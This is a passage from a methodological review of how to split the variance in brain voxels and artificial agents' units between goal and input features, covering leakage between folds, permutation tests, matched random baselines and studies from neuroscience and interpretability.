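Here r_I and r_G are the unit's correlations with the measured input and goal, and r_GI is the correlation between those two features. The earlier unit had weights of 0.6 on the goal and 0.3 on the input, and the two features had a correlation of 0.5, so α is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.4. The input feature would have to miss 60% of the relevant variance to explain away the goal effect. In the 80% row of the table, the formula gives 0.8, so missing 20% would be enough.

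In an artificial network every pixel is known exactly, so the error comes from the choice of features, and repeating the measurement won't reduce it. A researcher can instead describe the same frames in several ways, for example with pixels, embeddings and object positions from the simulator. If the goal's share changes a lot between descriptions, the result depends too heavily on the description. Wrong goal labels cause the opposite error, in which variance due to the goal is attributed to the input.

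### Input that a linear model can't use

The input features can contain all the relevant information and still leave some variance that is wrongly attributed to the goal, because a linear model can only add up their effects. Suppose a unit is active only when both red and a door are in view, and each is in view half the time, independently of the other. Columns for "red in view" and "door in view" explain 67% of the unit's variance. If the agent seeks the red door in 90% of the moments when both are in view and in 10% of all other moments, adding the goal explains another 10%, even though the unit responds only to what is on the screen. With an added column for "red and a door in view", the input features explain all of the unit's variance and the goal's unique share falls to zero.

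One test is to fit the model with the growing sets of input features planned earlier and check whether the goal's share shrinks. When it isn't obvious which input feature is missing, a researcher can train a small neural network to predict the unit from the input features, then add its predictions for held-out episodes to the linear model as an extra input column. A goal share that remains after this is much more convincing, but one that disappears is harder to interpret, because the small network may have decoded the goal from the view, for example from which door the agent is facing. The researcher should also use only the input features declared in advance, since a complete history of inputs would remove the goal's share in any deterministic network.

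Input features often cover too little time as well. Kolling and Toneva note that the language model in their comparison used 256 to 512 preceding words, while their property scores used only ten tokens of context. The model's unique variance may therefore partly reflect its longer context. Goal features have a similar advantage when they encode an earlier instruction and the input features describe only the current frame. Adding delayed copies of the input features tests for this, if the delays reach back far enough.

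### Autocorrelation and leaking folds

Each episode should be entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise, a model can score well by recognising which episode a moment came from.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be by reanalysing three sets of brain recordings used in Schrimpf and colleagues' influential comparison of 43 models. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI scan per sentence. The earlier analysis had randomly assigned sentences to training and test data, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both.

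Feghhi and colleagues built a feature space with no linguistic content. They started with one column per scan, equal to 1 for that scan and 0 for all others, then blurred the columns so that scans from the same passage had similar features and scans from different passages had no overlap. Under the random split, these features predicted the brain recordings better than the language model GPT-2 XL did. They also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

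The random split also changed which layers of the model appeared to match the brain best. Early and late layers scored highest when sentences were split at random, and middle layers did when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A leak can therefore inflate scores and also reverse a comparison between layers or feature spaces.

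The same features are also good for checking whether information leaks between folds when analysing a network. The researcher gives every time step its own column, blurs the columns within each episode and fits the usual regression. When whole episodes are held out, the training data contain no information about the columns for the test episodes, so this model can do better than predicting the mean only if the folds leak.

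### Permutation tests and noise ceilings

Even without a leak, two slowly changing signals can line up by chance. A permutation test estimates how often this happens. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the basic version, in which the researcher shuffles the model's predictions, recomputes R², and repeats this many times. These scores show what to expect if the predictions are unrelated to the activity. A common significance threshold is the score that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, which Dupré la Tour and colleagues also call the noise floor.

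Shuffling individual time steps sets the significance threshold too low, because it destroys the slow drift that produces chance matches. Suppose a goal feature and a unit are unrelated, but each keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next and adds fresh noise. Over 1,000 steps, their squared correlation will exceed 0.037 about 5% of the time, but shuffling single steps would put the threshold at 0.004. Block permutation avoids this by moving whole stretches of time while keeping the order within each one. Kolling and Toneva used 1,000 block permutations and recomputed the partition for each, so that every part, including the shared part, had its own threshold.

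A layer with 1,000 units will produce about 50 false positives at the 5% level, so the researcher also needs to correct for the number of tests. This is usually done by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the units declared significant. A permutation test can't detect the other problems described here. A leak raises the real score without raising the permuted ones, and goal variance created by poor input features will pass the test easily because it is a real statistical relationship.

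A voxel's noise ceiling is the reproducible share of its variance, which is the highest R² any model could reach. If a voxel's responses have a variance of 10, and 8 of that is variation between repetitions of the same stimulus, the ceiling is 0.2. Kolling and Toneva analysed only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.4.

A network with no random components has a noise ceiling of 1, so none of its unexplained variance is noise. Suppose a unit has a joint R² of 0.15, with 0.10 unique to the goal and 0.05 unique to the input. In a voxel with the same values and a ceiling of 0.2, these features would explain three-quarters of the variance that any model could explain. In the network, the other 85% of the unit's variance comes from something the researcher hasn't modelled, which could turn out to be input, so calling the unit "two-thirds goal" would be unjustified. If the network does have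 random components, such as noise added to its activations, the researcher can run it repeatedly from the same state and estimate a ceiling as for a brain.

### Matched random features

A large feature space may predict a unit well even if the hypothesis behind it is wrong, because thousands of arbitrary features computed from a frame retain a lot of information about that frame. This is a bigger concern than overfitting, which testing on held-out data already penalises.

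*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* checked for an artefact by comparing semantic features with random ones. The study extracted 16,384 features from a layer of GPT-2 XL using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations with many features, only a few of which are active at once. About 6,700 of the features had labels relating to meaning. These semantic features predicted brain activity on held-out stories with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.198 for the same number of randomly chosen features. Ridge regression favours features with higher variance, so the study also drew random features until their total variance matched that of the semantic set. These reached 0.213.

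The semantic features clearly did better than both baselines. But after squaring the correlations, the random features account for 48% and 56% as much variance as the semantic ones, so about half of the variance the semantic features explain can be explained without reference to meaning. The baselines were also matched only to the semantic set. The syntactic features scored 0.127, but comparing that with 0.198 would be fair only if the two sets were the same size.

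For the maze agent, a suitable baseline for the embeddings is an untrained vision model that produces the same number of features with the same total variance. If its features predict a unit as well as the embeddings do, the unit may not depend on the kinds of objects that the trained vision model distinguishes. The goal space needs a different baseline. When several targets share a category, such as "doors on the left", the researcher can assign the targets to arbitrary categories of the same sizes and check that the real categories predict the unit better.

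### When simple features explain most of a result

After switching to whole-passage splits, Feghhi and colleagues asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could account for. They started with the length of each sentence and its position in the passage, then added static word embeddings, which represent a word identically in every context. Next came embeddings for word senses (a computer mouse or a live one) and a description of sentence structure. At each stage they divided the variance shared with GPT-2 XL by the variance that GPT-2 XL explained alone:

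| Features in the simple model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| With static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| With word senses | 86% | 93% |
| With sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position alone accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. In the third dataset, recorded while people listened to stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than predicting the mean when whole stories were held out for testing.

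These calculations depend on a correction for joint models that score below one of their submodels, which sometimes happens because the additional features make the joint model overfit. Suppose the goal alone has an R² of 0.20, the image features alone 0.02 and the joint model only 0.17. The goal's unique variance is then 0.15 and the input's is −0.03. For each voxel, Feghhi and colleagues replace the joint score with the highest score among the joint model and its submodels. In this example, that raises the joint score to 0.20, the goal's unique variance to 0.18 and the input's to zero.

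Taking the best of several scores also favours scores that are high by chance. If the goal adds nothing and random error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.01, setting every negative difference to zero produces an average goal share of 0.004. When Feghhi and colleagues measure what GPT-2 XL adds, they limit this bias by requiring every candidate for the joint model to include GPT-2 XL, so the difference can still be negative. Even so, choosing the best submodel for each voxel raised the average R² of their largest simple model from 0.027 to 0.035 in one experiment and from 0.043 to 0.058 in the other. Part of that increase is a legitimate correction, but part is probably due to chance. Choosing the submodel on validation data and scoring it on test data would avoid the bias.

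Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data per person, and that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger with more data. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the follow-up by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), tested 44 models on the same three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Among models that use context, this relationship disappeared when whole passages, sentences or stories were held out. In every dataset, position, word rate and, for the passages, static word embeddings together accounted for at least 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained.

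Hadidi and colleagues don't extend this verdict to the whole field. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had split the data at random, and studies with longer stories and larger samples often find that better next-word predictors match the brain better. Other recent work is divided. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) concludes that controls explain the apparent matches in the data it analysed. According to *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, the correlations remain after the number of dimensions is reduced and occur only for models trained on human language.

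A simple feature can also account for a result without showing that the result is an artefact. Hadidi and colleagues note that brain activity that follows word position may reflect position itself, or meaning that builds up over the sentence. Likewise, if elapsed time accounts for everything that progress towards the door explains in a maze agent's unit, the unit may track time, or it may track progress in data where the two can't be separated. Only new data, such as episodes in which the agent has to wait or turn back, would show which one it tracks.

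### Untrained networks, shuffled goals and training seeds

One control that is possible in artificial networks but not in brains is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. The untrained network should receive the frames recorded from the trained agent, because its own actions would lead to different frames. It hasn't learned to pursue a goal, so any goal variance in its units must come from its input or from the analysis. Some is likely if the input includes an instruction, since random weights still pass on information about the words. The trained network's goal shares therefore need to exceed the untrained network's, not just zero.

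GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity even with random weights, which had led some researchers to suggest that its architecture is inherently brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced this to sentence length and position, which accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained model explained. One of the network's first operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of the outputs for all the words in a sentence grows with the sentence's length. The best layer differed across the ten sets of random weights they used, so a single untrained network is a poor baseline.

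As a control for the goal features, the researcher shuffles the goal labels between whole episodes, refits the model and recalculates the goal's unique variance, which should be close to zero. Unlike permuting the predictions, this preserves the input's contribution. If some goals are more common in some rooms, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each room to preserve the relationship between goal and scene. A clearly positive unique variance after shuffling suggests a fault in the analysis, such as a leak or a biased correction.

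The opposite control is to add a known goal signal to a unit's recorded activations and check that the analysis recovers it, because an analysis that finds no goal variance anywhere may lack the power to detect it.

Retraining the network from several random starting points, or seeds, shows whether a result belongs to the training procedure or to one network. Unit 37 in one network has no particular relationship to unit 37 in another, so the comparison has to use summaries, such as the share of units in a layer that pass a threshold. The number of seeds also limits how small the p-value can be. Kolling and Toneva had seven participants, so their one-sided test across them couldn't give a p-value below 1/2⁷, or 0.008. With five seeds the minimum is 0.031, and with four it is 0.063, which can't reach the 5% level even if every network shows the effect. Testing thousands of units from a single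 network doesn't make up for having too few seeds, because those units all share one training run.

### What an average over units can hide

Suppose ten units in a layer of 1,000 each have a goal-unique variance of 0.5, while the rest have none. The layer's average is 0.005. A very different layer, in which every unit has a goal-unique variance of 0.005, has the same average. A researcher who reported only the average would probably conclude in both cases that the layer barely represents the goal.

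Feghhi and colleagues checked whether the average for the untrained GPT-2 XL hid a small group of well-predicted voxels, and found that it didn't. For each voxel, they compared the squared errors, sentence by sentence, of models with and without the untrained network's features. The features improved predictions significantly in 1.8% of voxels in one experiment and 1.3% in the other, fewer than the 5% that chance would usually produce. After correction for the number of tests, they found no significant improvement in any voxel.

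Picking out the units with the highest estimated goal shares tends to overstate how much they depend on the goal. If no unit depended on the goal and each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of 1,000 estimates would still be about 0.03. Choosing the units on one set of episodes and measuring their goal shares on another avoids this bias. A small goal share can still matter, because some features may account for far more variance than others that the network uses just as much.

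### What to report

Readers can judge a split between goal and input features if the researcher reports the following:

- The features in each space, how many there are, and how far back in time they reach.
- How well the input and nuisance features predict each goal feature.
- How the data were divided into folds, and the score of a model that contains only autocorrelation.
- Whether each submodel had its own penalties, and whether scores are R², r² or r.
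- The score of every submodel as well as the parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* puts its shared variance at about 22% in one place and 28% in another, but it also prints the parts, which show that 28% is right.
- Any clipping or choice of the best submodel, and whether suppression or a negative score caused any negative shared variance.
- The block length, the number of permutations and the correction for multiple tests, with the size of each effect next to its significance.
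- The joint R² and the noise ceiling, or a statement that the network has no random components.
- The goal's unique variance with each richer set of input features, and how poor the input features would have to be to explain it away.
- The same analysis with matched random features, shuffled goals and untrained weights.
- Results for each training seed separately.
- The distribution of goal shares over units, and which data the researcher used to pick out the strongest.

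## What such splits have shown in brains and artificial networks

Most published splits come from brain recordings. Those most relevant to goals come from people and animals acting on what they perceive, because their goal can stay the same while the view changes, or the reverse.

### Driving a taxi in a scanner

Zhang and Gallant (2025), in *The cortical navigation network is organized into distributed functional gradients*, recorded six people's brain activity in a scanner for 110 to 180 minutes each while they played a taxi driver in a virtual world. They extracted 28,161 features from the game recordings, grouped into 38 feature spaces covering vision, movement and navigation. They fitted all 38 spaces at once with banded ridge regression, so navigation features competed with features describing what the driver saw and did to explain the brain activity.

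Zhang and Gallant then compared the voxels' fitted weights instead of dividing their R². Grouping voxels with similar weights revealed a network of 11 regions in visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex, each with its own combination of navigation features. When they arranged these voxels by how similar their weights were, the regions merged into one another without clear gaps, and the gradual change in weights matched gradients across the surface of the brain. When they arranged voxels from the whole cortex in the same way, the navigation network lay in the middle of a broad gradient from visual to motor areas.

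A full partition of 38 spaces would take about 275 billion models, so comparing weights is a practical alternative, though it provides weaker evidence. Even at one image per second, a three-hour scan would produce at most 10,800 images, far fewer than the number of features. With so little data per feature, the penalties strongly influence how the fit divides credit between correlated features. The results support the claim that navigation features help predict activity in these regions in a model that also includes vision and movement, but they don't establish what share of a region's variance is unique to the driver's destination.

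*Modelling navigation representations during naturalistic driving*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis on the taxi-driver task, describes a version with 33 feature spaces and over 20,000 features. The drivers used a steering wheel and pedals designed for use in a scanner. The thesis applies a model of route progress from rodent research to retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. The results suggest that this region represents route progress similarly in rodents and people, and that in people it responds much more strongly at the start of a route.

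Progress is a goal feature, so this result is among the more direct ones on goals. But the start of a route is presumably also when a driver learns the destination and plans how to get there. A model would need separate features for those events to show that the region tracks progress itself.

The thesis also reports that voxels' responses to the meaning of what is on screen shifted significantly between driving and passive film watching. A goal can change how a unit responds to its input without adding activity of its own. A researcher who fits each task separately would then attribute the activity to visual features both times, because the goal is constant within each fit. Detecting the effect of the task requires comparing the two fits or using a joint model with columns for combinations of task and input. People probably also see different things when driving and watching films, so some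 of the shift may come from the images.

### A corridor that looks the same twice

The taxi experiment uses regression to separate the effects of place and sight. *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation* (van Beest, Terry and colleagues, 2025) does much of this through the design of the experiment. Mice ran on a wheel to move through a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded identical. A neuron that responds only to a landmark should therefore respond equally in both halves, while a neuron active in only one half must depend on something besides the current view.

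The researchers also changed how far a turn of the wheel moved the mouse along the virtual corridor, which separated the distance it ran from its position in the corridor. They varied the contrast and loudness of the landmarks to separate the strength of a stimulus from its location. They recorded 15,694 neurons in 24 mice using Neuropixels probes, which are thin electrodes with many recording sites.

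The regression predicted each neuron's activity from position, sensory stimuli, reward and running speed. It used reduced-rank ridge regression, which describes all the neurons with a limited number of shared patterns. To test a predictor, van Beest and colleagues shifted it in time by a random amount and recomputed the score, 500 times. The predictor counted as significant if the real score was higher than almost all of the shifted ones. Unlike removing a feature space, shifting a predictor keeps the model the same size and the predictor just as smooth.

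Averaged across brain areas, running speed contributed significantly in 50.5% of neurons and reward in 16.2%. Position within a half, which follows the landmarks, contributed in 10.1%. Position that distinguishes the two halves contributed in 12.8%, including neurons in visual, motor and thalamic areas as well as the hippocampus, the region best known for such signals.

These percentages count neurons and don't measure variance. A neuron in which speed explains 2% of the variance counts as much as one in which it explains 50%, and a longer recording would make more neurons significant. Up to about 5% of neurons could also have passed the test by chance. The figures therefore can't show that speed explains three times as much of the variance in brain activity as reward does.

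These results support two more modest conclusions about the design of a similar study on a network. Movement was by far the most widespread signal, so a split without an action space could easily credit its variance to something else. In many regions, neurons with one kind of position signal were more likely to have the other kind too, so classifying each neuron as either "place" or "sight" would have lost information. Even this careful design can't rule out that some of the neurons that distinguish the two halves of the corridor track elapsed time, because the second half always comes later than the first.

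### Predicting video-game players' brains from artificial networks

Two studies from 2026 use the same brain recordings, from 32 people who learned simple video games in a scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with one minute per level. Objects appeared as coloured squares with abstract symbols, so players had to find out what each object did and how to win. Both studies use the activations of artificial networks as features to explain the activity of each voxel. A study of a network's own goals would have to explain the network's activations instead of using them as features.

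Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, asked which artificial networks best predict the players' brain activity. They fed each recorded moment of play to language models trained to reason step by step, and saved the models' activations at the end of the input, before any output. They also tested agents that had learned the games by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward).

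The banded ridge model had one feature space for the network's activations and three nuisance spaces for the player's key presses, the identity of the game and level, and time. Without the key-press space, activations that predict the player's next move could also predict motor cortex activity merely because the player was moving a finger. Botos and colleagues fitted the model to 21 of the players and tested it on levels left out of the training data.

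In visual areas, the activations of the best language models correlated with held-out brain activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, while those of the best reinforcement-learning agents stayed below 0.015. Trained language models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as networks of the same design with random weights, so the result depends on what the networks learned.

A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to 1% of the variance. Every player's game unfolds differently, and without repetitions it is hard to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the most variance any model could explain. The 1% could therefore be a large or a small part of that ceiling.

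The nuisance spaces also control for less than they seem to. Botos and colleagues take the part of the joint prediction that comes from the network's activations, correlate it with brain activity, and describe the result as the variance unique to the network. But a correlation doesn't depend on the size of a prediction, so a feature space with tiny weights can score as high as one with large ones.

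The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the maze unit that depends only on the goal. Redness has zero unique variance there, but its part of the prediction has a correlation of 0.72 with the unit, the same as redness on its own. The correlation is the same for any positive weight, whether it is the 0.31 that a heavy ridge penalty gives or the smaller weight that a lighter penalty gives. The error may be smaller when a space has thousands of features, but the score can still include variance that belongs to key presses or time. Subtracting the R² of a model with only the nuisance spaces from the full model's R² would avoid this.

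Further tests narrow down what the activations share with the brain. Scrambling their order in time lowered the score considerably. Neither hints in the prompt about the games nor cutting the record of earlier play to a tenth of its length made much difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match concerns the current state of the game, not planning or learning, which puts it closer to input than to goals. Their design would also make a goal hard to find, because the columns for game identity can account for any goal that stays the same throughout a game.

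### Splitting two prompts to the same network

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) divided the variance in these recordings between two sets of activations from one network. For each two-second scan, they gave the network four frames of the game and one of two prompts. The action prompt was to choose a move and briefly justify it, and the reasoning prompt was to analyse the scene step by step before recommending a move.

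The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, with UI-TARS, a related model further trained to operate software and play games. They fitted ordinary ridge regression and tested it on whole held-out scanner runs. The table gives each part, with its share of the joint total in brackets.

| Network | Unique to action prompt | Unique to reasoning prompt | Shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
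| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.006 (12.4%) | 0.004 (9.5%) | 0.035 (78.1%) |
| UI-TARS | 0.013 (25.6%) | −0.004 (−8.2%) | 0.042 (82.4%) |

Given the same prompt, the two networks predicted brain activity about equally well, so comparing overall scores would have missed this difference. The gap between the two prompts was significant for UI-TARS (p = 0.032) but not for Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.75). It was widest in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. There, UI-TARS had 34% unique to the action prompt and −14% unique to the reasoning prompt. A second pair of networks showed a similar pattern, although neither had a negative part across the whole brain.

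The table also shows where the negative share comes from. For UI-TARS, the activations from the action prompt alone explain 0.013 + 0.042 = 0.055, but both sets together explain only 0.051. Adding the reasoning activations made the predictions worse, which suggests overfitting. At full size, the two sets at four time lags have 28,672 columns, while five training runs provide only 1,415 scans. If the joint model is credited with 0.055, which it could have achieved by ignoring the reasoning activations, 31% is unique to the action prompt, nothing is unique to the reasoning prompt and 69% is shared. Banded ridge regression could have made this correction by raising the penalty on the reasoning activations.

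The parts also seem too large. For Qwen2.5-VL they add up to 0.045, but its predictions had an average correlation of 0.047 with activity across the cortex, which squares to about 0.002. A minority of very well-predicted voxels could raise the average R² to 0.045, but the parts may instead come from selected voxels or from unsquared correlations. It is therefore safer to compare each part's share of the total than its absolute value.

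Oota and colleagues attribute the pattern to the extra training of UI-TARS on actions. That seems plausible, but their encoding model has no feature space for key presses, and they show that the activations of both networks predict the players' actions. The larger action share in a motor area may therefore come partly from finger movements. The labels also overstate the difference between the prompts, since both ask for a move. The split shows how much two sets of activations overlap in predicting brain activity, and neither set isolates a goal.

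### How task and token account for a transformer's activations

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, explain the activations of an artificial network, which brings their work closer to the maze problem. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in a sequence that follows a hidden rule. In the simplest experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network has to infer which one. In another, each sequence is a Markov chain of six symbols, where the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. The network has to infer which of three tables of probabilities applies.

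The two explanations for a layer's activations are the task (which die or table) and the current token (the latest roll or symbol). Three tasks and six tokens make 18 combinations, called cells. Yan and colleagues average the activations in each cell and use analysis of variance to divide the total:

total variance = variance between cell averages + variance within cells

The residual variance ratio is the second term divided by the total. It equals 1 − R² for a regression with one column per cell, scored on the data used to fit it. Overfitting is a minor concern because each cell has about 170 of the 1,024 sequences per task. The calculation gives every cell equal weight, so task and token are uncorrelated and share no variance.

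A low ratio means that task and token together determine the activations, but it doesn't show whether their effects add up. To test this, Yan and colleagues divide the variance between cell averages into a task effect, a token effect and an interaction, which is the variance that the sum of the first two doesn't explain.

A unit recorded in two tasks with two tokens might average 4 and 2 for the two tokens in task 1, and 2 and 0 in task 2. Switching from task 1 to task 2 then lowers the activation by 2 for either token, so the effects are additive and the interaction is zero. If the last average is 4 instead of 0, the mean is 3 for both tasks and for both tokens. Neither task nor token then has any effect on its own, and the interaction accounts for all the variance between the four averages.

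The table gives both measures at the end of the sequence for each of the six layers. The interaction is a share of the variance between cells.

| Experiment and measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dice, residual ratio | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Dice, interaction | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
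| Markov, residual ratio | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Markov, interaction | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

Task and token together account for at least 93% of the variance in every layer. In a third experiment, a 16-layer network inferred the weights of a linear regression from examples. Its residual ratio was between 0.040 and 0.084 in the layers listed. In the dice experiment, the ratio is higher near the start of a sequence, where there are too few rolls to identify the die.

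Additivity holds well for the dice but fails in the last two layers of the Markov network, probably because those layers prepare the prediction. The next roll of a die depends only on which die it is, whereas the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on the combination of the table and the current symbol. In the last Markov layer, a regression with separate columns for task and token would have an R² of about 0.49, and adding a column for each task-token combination would raise it to 0.995.

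An agent's last layers may well behave the same way. The right move usually depends on the goal and the scene together, so columns for combinations of the two are likely to matter most there.

A layer that only copied the current token and contained no information about the task would also have a residual ratio of zero. The ratio measures how much variance a joint model leaves unexplained, so separating the task's contribution requires the further division into effects. The ratio also pools all 128 dimensions of a layer, so a few dimensions with high variance can dominate it.

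The task in these experiments is a fact about the sequence that the network can infer only from earlier tokens, not a goal in the sense of an outcome it steers towards. "Task beyond the current token" is therefore a summary of earlier input, as is the maze agent's remembered instruction. After many rolls, the frequency of each number identifies the die almost perfectly, so the split can't distinguish a unit that represents the die from one that represents the frequencies.

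Shorter sequences give some evidence of how the network forms this summary. Yan and colleagues describe the activations as a weighted mixture of the three tasks' typical patterns. As the network reads more of the sequence, the weights closely follow each task's probability given the tokens so far, as calculated with Bayes' rule.

A similar change appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model. The model received statements by one of three fictional characters, and a weight for each character measured how closely the model's activations matched that character's typical pattern. The weight on the right character rose from a third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. There are no exact probabilities to compare these weights with, so the result shows only that they move in the right direction.

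In a fourth experiment, Yan and colleagues hid a string of balanced brackets in a sequence of random tokens. Their features, the complete hidden string and the last three brackets the network had read, were a reasonable choice but failed badly where the network had to match a bracket with a much earlier one. The residual ratio at those positions rose to nearly 1.

Grouping the activations by the number of brackets still open, the obvious summary of such a string, left 58% to 84% of the variance unexplained. Grouping them by all the brackets so far left about 3%, so the network evidently keeps far more of the history than the task requires. Someone who had tested only the number of open brackets would have attributed the remaining variance to noise, or to any other feature that happened to correlate with the history.

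### When the target is a label

Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, report a partition that looks almost exactly like a split between goals and other features. They studied vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions, and asked whether the verb in an instruction, such as "push" or "fold", describes what a movement achieves or how the robot performs it.

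Li and colleagues analysed 27,271 recordings of a robot arm, with 17 verbs in the instructions. The "goal" space describes the first and last images of each recording, and the "motion" space describes the arm's movements and when its gripper opened and closed. They trained one classifier to recognise the verb from the images and another from the motion, then used ridge regression to predict the verb from the classifiers' internal representations. R² was 0.551 for both spaces together, with 0.122 unique to the goal and 0.046 unique to motion. The remaining 0.383, or 69.5% of the explained variance, was shared.

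This regression predicts the verb label, not the activation of any unit. The split shows that a movement's outcome and its form contain much of the same information about the verb, and that each adds a little. It can't show what a robot model's activations follow, because people controlled the arm remotely and the analysis included no robot model.

The word "goal" also means something different here. The first image shows what is in front of the robot before it acts, which this report counts as input. The last image shows what happened, which matches the intended outcome only if the attempt succeeded.

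Li and colleagues checked the result with a different measure, bits of information about the verb. The goal gave 1.483 bits, motion 1.260 and both together 1.542. The shared part is therefore 1.201 bits, or 78% of the total, with 0.282 bits unique to the goal and 0.059 unique to motion. Both measures give the same order, but the goal's unique part is 2.6 times as large as motion's with R² and 4.8 times as large with bits, so the order seems more reliable than the ratio. The bits come from held-out recordings, but Li and colleagues don't state whether the R² does.

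The average over verbs also hides large differences. "Move" and "put" make up 65% of the recordings and account for about two-thirds of the information unique to motion. For "fold", motion adds nothing, presumably because a folded cloth is easy to recognise in the last image.

Many robot models use a limited vocabulary of movement codes, and Li and colleagues found that the usual ways of building one lose information about verbs. They trained a new vocabulary so that a language model could also reconstruct the instruction from its codes. In simulated tasks, a robot model with this vocabulary succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% for one with a similar vocabulary that lacked the language training. The improvement suggests that information about verbs helps a robot model, although Li and colleagues don't claim to know how the model uses it.

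### Foraging agents and a language model in a grid

Other researchers have recorded the activations of agents that clearly pursue something, but have analysed them differently. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a game in which an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The arena is 96 × 96 cells, and the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half their maximum values. The agent's memory is a recurrent layer of 512 units, which carries information from one step to the next.

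Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied agents that first explored a new arena and later returned directly to food patches they had already found. They used regression to predict which patch an agent would return to, based on its history with each one. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Being close to water made no difference. The regression weights describe what the agent's choices depend on, but they don't show which units, if any, represent the chosen patch.

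The other analysis applies ridge regression to the 512 activations to predict the agent's position, relative to its present one, at various past and future times. Because this is a probe, it doesn't measure how much of any unit's variance the agent's path explains.

A probe that can predict an agent's future position from its activations hasn't necessarily found a plan. An agent that has just moved left will often still be moving left a few steps later, so activations that contain only its current direction would also predict where it will be. To be evidence of a plan, the probe's predictions would have to be better than those of a model based on current position and direction. In some experiments, the researchers had also trained the agents to report their own position, which partly explains why position can be found in their activations.

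Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B in text grids has the same gap. It used probes to recover the goal's approximate location and some of the model's later moves. But it didn't divide the variance of any unit, and it had no competing set of input features to separate the goal from the symbol marking it in the prompt.

### The study that is still missing

No published study appears to have fitted banded ridge regression with goal and perceptual features to the hidden units of an artificial agent. The taxi-driver experiment used these feature spaces and this method, but on voxels. Yan and colleagues explain the activations of a network that only predicts sequences. The foraging agents have varied needs and recorded activations, but nobody has partitioned the variance of their units.

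ForageWorld would be a reasonable place to start, because an agent looks for different things at different times in one episode. The goal space could contain the patch the agent heads for next and whether it then eats, drinks or sleeps. The input space would describe the visible window. Actions, elapsed time and the agent's position would be nuisance features. Simmons-Edler and colleagues already record the activations, actions and game state at every step, so the regression itself would need little new data.

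The agent's hunger, thirst and fatigue would be harder to classify, because the agent observes them directly, as inputs, but they also largely determine what it looks for. Including hunger in the input space might bring the goal's unique variance close to zero, even if the agent represents its next destination. Leaving hunger out would make a unit that only registers hunger look like a goal unit.

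A researcher could separate the two by comparing moments when the agent is equally hungry but returns to different patches. Another option is to vary the agent's food and water levels while keeping its location and view the same. These comparisons would require new episodes, since an agent that forages freely will rarely produce such closely matched moments.

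## Testing whether the network uses what the split finds

Unique variance measures how much of a unit's activity varies with the goal, not how much the agent's behaviour depends on that activity. Later layers can suppress a strong signal or amplify a weak one. Suppose a layer of the maze agent contains a scene signal with a variance of 49 and an independent goal signal with a variance of 1. The next layer adds them together, with a weight of 0.1 on the scene and 5 on the goal. The goal accounts for only 2% of the variance in the earlier layer (1/50). In the sum, the scene contributes a variance of 0.49 (49 × 0.1²) and the goal contributes 25 (1 × 5²), so the goal accounts for 98%.

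A regression on the first layer's activations can't reveal those weights. To find out which signals the agent's behaviour depends on, a researcher has to change the activations.

### A reliable computation with little variance

In trained networks, too, the share of variance a feature explains can differ from how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which a small network learned to classify lists of binary values by two independent features. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified new examples perfectly by both. In the last layer before the output, where both classifications need only a linear readout, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

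Single units showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even the units with information about the hard feature tended to have more of their variance explained by the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that explained the most variance would probably have missed one of the network's two tasks.

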